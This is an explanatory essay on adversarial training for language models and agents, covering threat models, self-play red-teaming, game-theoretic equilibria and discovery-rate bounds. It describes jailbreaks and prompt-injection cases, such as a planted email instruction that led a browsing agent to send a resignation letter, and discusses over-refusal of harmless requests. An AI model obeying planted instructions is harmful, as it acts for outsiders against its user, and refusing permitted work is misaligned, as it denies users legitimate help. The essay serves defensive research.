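# When adversarial training of AI systems can stop, and the attacks it has not yet found

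## Attackers, defenders and what it means to finish training

Adversarial training is a way to make an AI system harder to fool or misuse. Developers attack the system, train it on the attacks that succeed, then attack it again. The attacker is the person or AI model that searches for failures, and the defender is the system being trained. Early work applied the method to programs that label images. Companies now apply it to the language models behind chatbots and to agents, which are language models that can also act for a user, such as by reading email or browsing the web.

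Adversarial training has no built-in criterion for when to stop. A developer can always run another round, and a round that yields no new attack may mean either that the defender has become strong or that the attacker was weak.

### The goal in one line

Image classifiers are the easiest place to see what the training aims at. An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the network now labels it wrongly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a network that withstands such changes as

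$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The min-max objective is easiest to read from the inside out. Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds to the picture whichever change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ makes the loss as large as possible (the "max"). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this maximum loss over pictures from the data $\mathcal{D}$. In training, the defender adjusts $\theta$, the network's internal parameters, to make that average as small as possible (the "min").

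In their experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contained every change that shifts each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. If training brings the loss close to zero for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no permitted attack fools the network. This guarantee covers only $\mathcal{S}$, so a network that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture. It also depends on finding the highest loss in $\mathcal{S}$, which is generally infeasible for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that raises the loss and returns to $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other searches of the same type would not find much higher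 losses, though they granted that an isolated point with a much higher loss could exist.

Even in this tidy setting, the results were mixed. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network still classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but a second network did so for only 46% of small colour photographs.

### What the attacker may do

Language has no obvious counterpart to "a small change to each pixel", because an attacker can write anything. Developers therefore specify the permitted attacks in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what it can alter, what it knows and how much of the system it can see.

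Two types of attack dominate the literature. A jailbreak is an input, usually supplied by the user, that gets a model to break its own safety rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read while it works for someone else. The difference matters for training because a model that never writes anything harmful can still follow injected instructions. For example, it might forward an email, which is an ordinary action, but at the request of an outsider rather than the user.

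*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed threat model for Google's Gemini. The attacker wants the agent to send out a user's private information. It can put text into an email or document that the agent will fetch, but it cannot change the user's own request. It may know roughly what the user tends to ask, but it does not know the private data in advance. While preparing the attack, it can see the model's outputs and, in a stronger version, the probabilities the model assigned to them. An attack succeeds only if the model issues a specific command that sends the private data to the attacker. If any of these terms changes, for example if the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, a different set of attacks becomes possible and an earlier finding of robustness no longer applies.

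### One round against an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how such a round works for Atlas, a web browser that an agent can operate. OpenAI built the attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that succeeds. The attacker drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before choosing a final version. In one case, it planted an instruction in an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

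The next step is to judge whether the attack succeeded. A simple program can check whether a resignation letter was sent. Whether an answer is harmful is harder to judge, and developers often leave that to another model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such judges can themselves be tricked, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. A bad judge also harms training. If it misses real failures, the defender never learns from them, and if it accepts fake ones, the attacker learns to produce more fakes.

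Then the developers train the defender. OpenAI prioritizes the attacks that currently beat the agent, training it to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user wanted. Some findings lead to fixes outside the model, for instance in monitoring. The attacker then starts again on the new version, where its old methods should work less well.

In self-play, attacker and defender train at the same time instead of taking long turns. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both roles. As attacker, the model receives a plain request and makes it more devious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning. Other models score the exchange, and both roles learn from the score. The argument for training them together is that an attacker facing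 a frozen defender tends to over-learn that defender's particular flaws, and a defender that trains on old attacks is always behind.

### Why refusing everything does not work

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can decline to answer. If the loss counts only harmful outputs, a model can minimize it by refusing every request, but that model is useless. Similarly, an email agent that won't open any email is safe from instructions planted in emails but can't do its job. The milder form of this fault is usually called over-refusal.

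So the training has to penalize the defender for refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues give the attacker both harmful and harmless requests, and have it make the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses reward for the reverse. The attacker can therefore win by provoking a needless refusal. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) likewise reward agents for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack. Some evidence suggests that the loss of usefulness can be small. Shi and colleagues hardened Gemini without a noticeable loss on other tasks, though they add that this took a concerted effort. Any claim about robustness needs an accompanying figure for harmless requests, because a model can also appear robust by refusing too much.

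### Success rates, budgets and attackers that adapt

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches its goal, but it means little without the number of tries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% if the attacker gets ten tries, but the second model's rate is zero if the attacker gets only one. The number of tries matters just as much when attacks succeed by chance. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

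The attack budget includes computing power, time and money as well as the number of tries, and attacks with the same number of tries can differ widely in computation and success rate. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attack methods on the same small model, with the same 200 harmful requests and ten tries each, the success rates were 36%, 86% and 98%. The least successful method also used by far the most computation, because each of its steps tested 128 candidate wordings on the target model.

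Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could beat it in a day.

Many developers test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but this can miss attackers who study the defence and adapt their methods to it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with such adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a red-teaming contest (an organised attempt to break the systems) collectively succeeded in all of them.

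The same distinction applies to training. A defender trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. Under the min-max objective, each attack comes from a new search against the current defender. Nasr and colleagues argue from the record in image recognition that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the type of attack used in the search.

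### Three things "complete" can mean

Someone who calls adversarial training complete could be making any of three claims.

In the most modest sense, training is finished when the run stops improving, meaning that further rounds no longer change the attacker's success rate. A developer can see this on a chart, but it is a fact about only one attacker and one defender.

A more useful claim is that the system resists a stated attacker, with a given threat model and budget. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes such a claim about universal jailbreaks, which work on at least a set share of the requests in some area of harm. For certain models and areas, no method in its test pool was a universal jailbreak. It concludes with 95% confidence that if one exists there, an attacker trying candidates one at a time would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This estimate does not apply to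 attackers who work some other way.

The strongest claim is that no successful attack exists. Testing cannot establish this for a system that accepts free text. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at best fail to prove a defence broken. Shi and colleagues, writing about Gemini, similarly say that nobody can list every possible attack and that formal worst-case guarantees so far cover only small models in toy settings.

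A hypothetical case shows how one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose an email agent trains against an attacker that knows only one trick, posing as an administrator. The attacker's success rate starts at 60%, falls to zero by the twentieth round and stays there. Training has stopped improving the agent because it now resists the only trick the attacker knows. Then a person who is free to change methods sends an email that presents the malicious step as part of the user's own task, and the agent obeys. The agent does not resist this second attacker, so a successful attack exists. The success rate in training did not reveal this weakness because the first attacker never tried that kind of email.

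Something close to this has happened with Meta SecAlign, a language model whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, so more training against that set could have lowered the rate by at most two percentage points. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive search on the same kind of agent tasks and reached a success rate of 96%.

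### Four views of the end point

Researchers disagree about which of these claims adversarial training can hope to support, and their answers fall into four groups.

Liu and colleagues argue that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. By their argument, no attack would succeed once training had truly settled, but they concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

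In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) supply a theory for the view that training ends when few or no attacks remain undiscovered. They prove that a defender will eventually cover a finite set of attacks if testing always has some chance of finding each attack not yet covered and if repairs work and last.

Ehghaghi and colleagues would accept imperfect robustness, and want the defender to make attacks require more resources than realistic opponents would be willing to spend.

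Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on Microsoft's experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to treat it as a lasting risk that they must manage. None of them takes this as a reason to stop. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair because these raise the attacker's costs, which puts them close to Ehghaghi and colleagues in practice. The two groups still differ on whether any cost would be high enough for a developer to say that the job is done.

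## The view that training ends at an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues give the most definite answer about when adversarial training is finished. They say it is finished when the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Their safety claim covers even prompts that nobody has tried, because if any prompt still worked, the attacker could gain by switching to it.

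### Why an equilibrium would be safe

In the game, the attacker sends a prompt $a$, the defender replies, and a judge model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. Let $V(A,D)$ be the average score when the attacker uses strategy $A$ and the defender uses strategy $D$.

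The proof needs one more assumption, that a plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. Suppose $(A^*,D^*)$ is an equilibrium. The defender could always abandon $D^*$ and refuse everything, which would earn 0 against any attacker. Since it cannot gain by switching, it must already earn at least that much:

$$V(A^*,D^*)\;\ge\;V(A^*,\text{refuse everything})\;=\;0$$

The attacker could likewise abandon $A^*$ and send one particular prompt $a$ every time. The average score would then be whatever the defender earns on that prompt, written $r(a,D^*)$. If this were lower than $V(A^*,D^*)$, the attacker would gain by switching. So for every prompt $a$,

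$$r(a,D^*)\;\ge\;V(A^*,D^*)\;\ge\;0$$

A harmful reply would have scored −1, so the defender's reply to $a$ must be safe.

The proof uses only two facts: the defender has one move that is safe against every prompt, and the attacker may send any prompt. It therefore does not depend on how the models work inside. The proof gives Liu and colleagues a further reason to train both sides, because an attacker that has stopped learning will not switch to a prompt that works, and the second step of the proof then fails.

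### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues call their version of the game Self-RedTeam. They ran it on five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, starting from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the requests, and the defender saw the rest unaltered.

They compared self-play with training only one side. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. A defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks soon handled that set almost perfectly, but it did worse than the self-play defender on attacks from elsewhere. The figures below are for the largest Qwen model, which received each harmful request once. The requests come from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests.

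| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Win rate in general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with chat examples | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with chat examples | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model. Both kinds of training made the model worse at ordinary conversation until Liu and colleagues mixed in chat examples. This narrowed self-play's lead in safety but did not eliminate it.

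These gains are real but fall well short of the theorem's guarantee. By the end of training, the defender replied harmlessly to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that it was approaching the safe region their theory predicts. Yet between 21% and 54% of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded against the five finished models, whereas none would succeed at an exact equilibrium with an accurate judge.

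### An average can hide a harmful reply

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Liu and colleagues' proof treats each prompt as having a single reply. If replies vary, the same steps bound only the average score for each prompt.

That is a weaker guarantee, since safe replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose the defender replies harmfully to some prompt one time in three and otherwise gives a safe reply that scores 1. Its average is 1/3, which is above zero. An equilibrium can contain this flaw if the attacker never sends that prompt and already holds the average score to 1/3 or less. The flaw doesn't lower the defender's score because the prompt never comes up, and the attacker would gain nothing by sending it. The problem disappears only if every safe reply scores 0, because then a single harmful reply would pull the average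 below zero.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, raise this objection and adopt a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a game where players take turns, this requires each player to make the best possible move at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. The defender must therefore give its best-scoring reply to every possible prompt. A refusal always scores at least 0, so the defender never gives a reply that scores below 0.

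The proof requires only that the defender reply optimally to every prompt, whatever the attacker does. The theorem is sound, but training still has to produce such a defender, which is the difficult part. The defender learns only from the prompts it receives, so its replies to other prompts improve only if that learning carries over. Wen and colleagues accept that nobody can compute such an equilibrium exactly for a large language model, and they approximate it by training each side in turn while the other stays frozen.

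MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that a single model in both roles receives conflicting updates, and begins by teaching the attacker 20 ways to rewrite a request. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, disguised harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded 36.5% of the time before training, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC, with one try each. Five automated methods from outside the training loop, which search for a working prompt, did better against the MAGIC model, succeeding on between 11% and 55% of harmful requests.

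One of Wen and colleagues' comparisons complicates the case for training both sides. When they kept the attacker frozen throughout, only 12.7% of WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against the resulting defender, compared with 19.8% when both sides were trained. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of a set of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the other defender. So training the attacker made the defender safer in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but here it mostly kept the defender from refusing too much. This may be because Wen and colleagues' frozen attacker could already use 20 strategies, and so provided better training than a fixed set of prompts.

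### What the guarantee takes for granted

In both theorems, "safe" means that the judge gave a score of at least 0. If the judge overlooks a harmful reply, neither player has any reason to change it. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with one judge also improved when a different judge scored it. Still, judges do not agree closely. Using different judges, Liu and colleagues report a 30.3% attack success rate and Wen and colleagues 36.5% for the same untrained Qwen model on the same benchmark, though other settings may have differed too.

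The assumption about refusals is also a problem, because in practice the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by restricting the game to defenders that obey this rule, and they state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof relied on a defender that refuses everything, which the rule excludes. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. Such a defender has to tell the two apart even when the attacker has disguised them, which is the skill the training is meant to teach. If the best available fallback can guarantee an average of only −0.1, then the theorem can guarantee only −0.1 for each prompt.

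The second step of the proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, any number of times. Self-RedTeam's attacker has less freedom. It starts from a given request, earns a reward for keeping that request's intent, and is penalized for drifting far from the original model's way of writing. A prompt that it cannot produce, or that would incur too large a penalty, can remain harmful at an equilibrium of this narrower game, and outsiders can still use that prompt because they don't face these limits.

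Extra rewards for the attacker weaken the guarantee in a similar way. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected kinds of attack. This encourages exploration, but the game is no longer zero-sum, and the attacker may ignore a prompt that works to get the bonus elsewhere. If the bonus is at most $b$, the second step shows only that each prompt averages at least $-b$.

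Finally, no real training run reaches an exact equilibrium. Suppose instead that neither side could gain more than a small amount $e$ by switching, which makes the pair an approximate equilibrium. The same two steps still work, but each one loses $e$. Refusing everything would earn 0, so the defender must already earn at least $-e$. No single prompt can lower the score by more than a further $e$. For every prompt $a$,

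$$r(a,D^*)\;\ge\;V(A^*,D^*)-e\;\ge\;-2e$$

With $e=0.01$, every prompt averages at least −0.02. If all safe replies score 0, no prompt draws a harmful reply more than 2% of the time. However, 100 independent tries with a prompt at that limit would produce at least one harmful reply about 87% of the time. If safe replies can score as much as 1, the same bound allows harmful replies up to 51% of the time.

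The value of $e$ also depends on the best possible opponent, which may be much stronger than the opponent in training. Estimating how much the best opponent could gain, known as measuring exploitability, is a separate problem.

### A game in which training never settles

Liu and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) show in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it may not, even in a game simple enough to work through by hand.

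Their defender is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results, and predicts class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Suppose a single feature averages 0.3 in class +1 and −0.3 in class −1, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.5 in either direction. In each round, the attacker finds the most damaging shift against the current classifier, and the defender then retrains from scratch on the shifted data.

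A classifier that starts with a positive weight associates high values with class +1, so the attacker lowers the values in that class by 0.5 and raises those in the other class by 0.5. Class +1 now averages −0.2. Low values indicate class +1 in this data, so the defender learns a negative weight. The attacker's best response is then to raise class +1 and lower the other class, which brings the average of class +1 to 0.8.

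| Round | Weight at the start | Average of class +1 after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | Negative |

The attack depends only on the sign of the weight, so the defender keeps retraining on the same two datasets and learning the same two weights. This cycle never ends, even though each update is a perfect response to the last attack.

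This game does have an equilibrium, at a weight of zero. The attacker shifts each class by exactly 0.3, so that both average zero and the feature carries no information. The defender then ignores the feature, so no other shift would do more damage, and neither side can gain by changing its move. The rounds above never reach this equilibrium because an attacker that always picks the most damaging shift against a nonzero weight uses the full 0.5 it is permitted, rather than 0.3.

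The defender can reach the equilibrium by using the min-max objective, which means choosing the weight that does best after the attacker has replied. A small positive weight $w$ gains $0.3w$ on average from the feature and loses $0.5w$ to the attack, so the best choice is zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that this method works for every game in the family they study. The method relies on an exact formula for the attacker's best reply, which exists for linear classifiers but not for large neural networks.

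Balcan and colleagues prove that, with many features and under certain conditions, the weights do not settle down by shrinking towards zero as they flip sign. Their data has one feature that the attacker cannot overturn and many weak ones that it can. The attack size must be more than twice the average of each weak feature, the variances must stay bounded, and both the number of weak features and the penalty on large weights must be large enough. An average of 0.3 and an attack size of 0.5 would not qualify, because 0.5 is less than twice 0.3. In a simulation with about 2,000 weak features, round-by-round training produced a classifier that was right on all of the data without an attack but on none of it under attack. Training that looked one move ahead scored 70% in both cases.

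It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The endless flipping happens when the defender adapts completely to the latest attack, whereas real training takes small steps. When Balcan and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits with only one small update per round, the two methods were about equally robust, and the difference in robustness grew as they allowed more updates per round. But small steps don't always prevent cycling. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras that a standard family of gradual learning rules also cycles in zero-sum games.

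Claims that language-model training has converged rest on weaker evidence than this. Wen and colleagues tested saved versions of their attacker against saved versions of their defender on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved early on and then found less and less, and they conclude that the game reached an equilibrium. But every attacker in that test came from the same training run, so the test cannot show what a different attacker would find. *CHASE* (2026) describes a similar system in which the gain per round shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points, and calls this the characteristic signature of a converging game. Two figures are weak evidence of a trend, and an attacker that was running out of new attacks would produce the same pattern. The results show signs of this, as the average convincingness of the attacker's successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5 over three rounds.

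Yu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote MAGIC, are more sceptical. They write that standard training of this kind settles into a "shallow equilibrium" in which the attacker repeats a few methods and the defender trains on little else. They also describe defenders that become more vulnerable to earlier attacks as the attacker moves on to new ones, as one would expect if training were going in cycles. Their remedy is to store successful attacks and mix old ones into each round.

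### When an equilibrium exists at all

A game may also have no pure equilibrium, in which each side settles on one fixed strategy. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that none exists for a broad class of image-recognition games in which attacks carry a small penalty. Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only the pictures that it can push across the classifier's boundary. After the attack, no pictures of class +1 remain in the strip just inside the boundary on the +1 side, so any pictures still there belong to class −1. The defender would do better to relabel the strip, but this moves the boundary and gives the attacker a reason to change its strategy too.

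Balcan and colleagues do find a pure equilibrium, and the two results are compatible because their attacker faces no penalty for pointless shifts. With even a small penalty, their equilibrium at zero would no longer be an equilibrium. The attacker would not shift the feature against a classifier that ignores it, so the feature would become informative again.

Pinot and colleagues show that some random mixture of classifiers beats any single fixed one in their game. In a mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random among several strategies, and neither can do better by changing its probabilities. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that when both sides may randomize, approximate equilibria exist under mild technical conditions. Exact equilibria also exist if, for example, the defender mixes a finite number of classifiers.

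They illustrate this with points on a line. Half the points belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns class +1 to everything left of −1/2, and the other assigns it to everything right of 1/2. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause every point to be misclassified. If the defender flips a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still move all the points of class +1 to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But it has to guess whether to move each point of class −1 left or right, and it guesses correctly half the time. The error rate therefore falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker also chooses the direction by flipping a coin, neither side can do better by changing its strategy, as long as the defender has only these two classifiers.

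For language models, whether an equilibrium exists is the smaller worry. Prompts and replies of limited length form a finite, though enormous, set, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His result assumes that players can adopt any strategy, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the one that the equilibrium requires.

### Populations that go round in circles

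A deployed model faces many attackers at once, and a developer may run several versions of a defence. The same mathematics covers these populations if a mixed strategy that uses one method 30% of the time is treated as a population in which 30% of the attackers use it. An equilibrium is then a mixture of types in which no type, present or absent, would do better than those already there. A mixture is stable if the population returns to it after a disturbance, which is a separate condition from being an equilibrium.

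Matching pennies is the standard example of a game whose equilibrium lacks this kind of stability. Suppose attackers have two methods, and each defender can guard against only one. An attack succeeds unless the defender guards against the method used. Let $x$ be the share of attackers who use the first method and $y$ the share of defenders who guard against it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=1/2$. If either share were different, the other population would have a reason to shift.

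Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary theory in which types that do better than their population's average become more common, at a rate proportional to their advantage. If a success is worth 1 to the attacker and a failure −1, with the reverse for the defender, the shares change at the rates

$$\dot{x}=2x(1-x)(1-2y),\qquad \dot{y}=2y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

Suppose that 80% of attackers use the first method while the defenders are evenly split. Guarding against the first method now works better, so more defenders do it. Attackers then shift to the second method, defenders follow them, and eventually the first method works better again. Differentiation shows that the quantity $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes. It reaches its maximum only at the equilibrium, so a population that starts anywhere else never reaches it. In this example, both shares swing between 20% and 80% indefinitely. If the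 populations adjust in separate rounds, as they do in training, a natural version of the same rule makes the swings grow.

A developer who watched only the overall attack success rate would see it vary much less, between 40% and 60%. The average over a whole cycle is more informative. Each share averages exactly one half, its equilibrium value, and in many zero-sum games averages also match the equilibrium even when play keeps cycling. This supports training against a mixture of past attackers, and perhaps deploying a mixture of defenders. If a company releases only its latest model, that model comes from one point in the cycle and may be far from the average.

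### Why attacks can continue at an equilibrium

Neither side can improve its position at an equilibrium, but the defender's position can still be bad. In matching pennies, half of all attacks succeed at the equilibrium, however long play continues. In Meunier and colleagues' example, the equilibrium error rate is 75%.

Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees a better outcome only because its defender can always refuse. An image classifier has no safe option like this, since any label it gives may be wrong. The equilibrium is therefore only as safe as the response the defender can fall back on. A chatbot can decline a dangerous request without losing much usefulness, but an email agent has to read email, so its developers need a fallback that still lets it do its job, such as reading a message without obeying any instructions in it. The agent then has to recognize which text is an instruction from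 an outsider, and it may get that wrong.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) describes another way attacks can persist. A defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a hardened one that is less accurate on normal pictures. If nobody attacked, the defender would switch to the ordinary classifier, which would make attacks worthwhile again. For a certain range of costs, the only equilibrium has both sides randomizing, so some attacks always take place. Using published accuracy figures, Samsinger and colleagues calculate that the hardened classifier is worth using only if more than about 17% of pictures are attacks. If the two classifiers cost the same to run, a mixed equilibrium would keep the share of attacks at exactly that threshold. When attacking costs almost nothing, the attacker attacks at every opportunity.

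All of these equilibria also assume a fixed set of strategies. Suppose an attacker in the matching-pennies population discovers a third method, which no defender guards against. It succeeds every time, while the two old methods succeed half the time, so attackers switch to it and the old equilibrium no longer holds. Neither side had made a mistake, but the half-and-half mixture was an equilibrium only among the methods that attackers knew about.

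## The view that training ends when few attacks remain undiscovered

A newly discovered attack can upset an equilibrium, so another approach is to consider how many attacks remain undiscovered. Training is then finished when none remain, or when those that do are so hard to find that the risk is acceptable. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under certain conditions, repeated testing and repair will eventually leave no attacks undiscovered. When those conditions are in doubt, testers can try to estimate from data how many remain.

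### A guarantee for a finite list of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan start with a fixed list of $N$ attacks. An attack can be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools available to the model. In each round, testers look for attacks that still work and developers repair what they report. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Developers repair every reported attack by the next round.
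- Later updates never undo a repair.
- In every round, whatever has happened before, testers have at least a probability $e$ of finding each attack that still works.

Testers may prefer some attacks to others and change their preferences as they learn, as long as every working attack always has at least an $e$ chance of being discovered.

A single attack survives a round only if the testers miss it, which has a probability of at most $1-e$. It therefore survives $t$ rounds with a probability of at most $(1-e)^t$. The probability that at least one of the $N$ attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities, so

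$$P(\text{some attack still works after } t \text{ rounds})\;\le\;N(1-e)^t$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the process finishes eventually with probability 1. To find out how long it takes, choose an acceptable probability $d$ of being unfinished. Since $1-e$ is never more than $\exp(-e)$, it is enough to make $N\exp(-et)$ no larger than $d$, which gives

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(N/d)}{e}$$

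For 10,000 attacks and 95% confidence, $d$ is 0.05 and the logarithm is about 12.2. The developer needs 1,221 rounds if $e$ is 0.01, but 122,061 rounds if $e$ is 0.0001. The length of the list matters much less. The developer needs only 1,912 rounds for ten million attacks if $e$ is still 0.01.

In practice, though, a longer list tends to make each attack harder to find. If testers try one attack per round, picked at random from 10,000, then $e$ is 0.0001. If they pick from ten million, $e$ falls to $10^{-7}$ and the formula gives about 191 million rounds. With free text the list is far longer, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{470}$ different sequences of 100 words, too many for anyone to clear one at a time.

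The process is practical only if one repair stops many attacks. Majumdar and Chavan extend the theorem to families of attacks, where finding any member leads to a repair that stops the whole family. Suppose the 10,000 attacks fall into 100 families of 100, and testers again try one random attack per round. Repairing attacks individually takes 97,876 rounds on average, while repairing whole families takes 519. If a repair works only half the time, and a failed one does no damage, the theorem still holds with half the original chance per round. A family that testers rarely find can still delay the whole process.

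### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee no longer holds if any attack on the list has no chance of being found. This was the case for the email agent whose attacker could use only one trick.

The chance of discovery can also fall over time, for example because an attacker model comes to rely on a few methods. Majumdar and Chavan prove that an attack will still be found eventually if the sum of its chances of discovery over all rounds grows without limit, so the speed of the decline matters. Suppose that from the second round onwards, testers have a chance of $1/t$ of finding a certain attack in round $t$. The probability that it survives through round $n$ is then $1/n$, which goes to zero. If the chance is $1/t^2$ instead, the attack has a 50% probability of never being found. A developer watching the run would have trouble telling these two cases apart.

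Repairs must also last, which is difficult in language models because further training can weaken earlier safety training. Even a low rate of forgetting prevents the repairs from being completed. Suppose testers find and repair each working attack with a probability of 1% per round, and each repaired attack starts working again with a probability of 0.01% per round. In the long run, about 1% of the attacks will work at any time, or about 99 out of 10,000.

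Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping every confirmed attack in a test collection, along with harmless requests that the system must still accept, and running the whole collection on each update. They built a small version that tests input filters. A model whose answers are partly random needs repeated tests and a stated limit on how often an attack may succeed, because one safe reply is weak evidence. The collection can show that earlier repairs still work, but it provides no information about undiscovered attacks.

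### Lists that keep growing

New capabilities make new attacks possible. When developers let a model read longer inputs, for instance, attackers can use methods that need more text than the old limit allowed. Majumdar and Chavan model the possible attacks as a list that is finite at any time but may grow forever. In their model, each attack has its own minimum chance of discovery from when it becomes possible.

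They prove that, with probability 1, every attack on the growing list is eventually repaired for good, but there may still be an open attack at every moment. Suppose new features make ten new attacks possible at the start of each month, and testers have a 50% chance of finding each open attack during the month. Each attack has only about a one in 4,000 chance of lasting a year. Yet the number open at the start of a month averages about 20 (ten new ones, five from the month before, and so on) and never settles at zero.

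If input length has a fixed limit, the list is finite again, and the theorem guarantees a time after which every attack within that limit is covered. Under these assumptions, a developer who stops adding capabilities can finish the repairs, but one who keeps adding them may always have something left to repair. Majumdar and Chavan conclude that eventual protection against each attack does not make the current risk negligible, and they then study how much a defender should spend to deter attackers.

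### What a test with no failures shows

The theorem takes $e$ as given, but testers cannot measure their chance of finding an attack they do not know about. They can only estimate how often attacks of the kind they have been trying would succeed.

The simplest case is a test in which no attack succeeds. If attacks succeed with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the largest value for which this probability is at least 5%. It satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, and for small $p$ it is very close to $3/n$. This approximation is called the rule of three.

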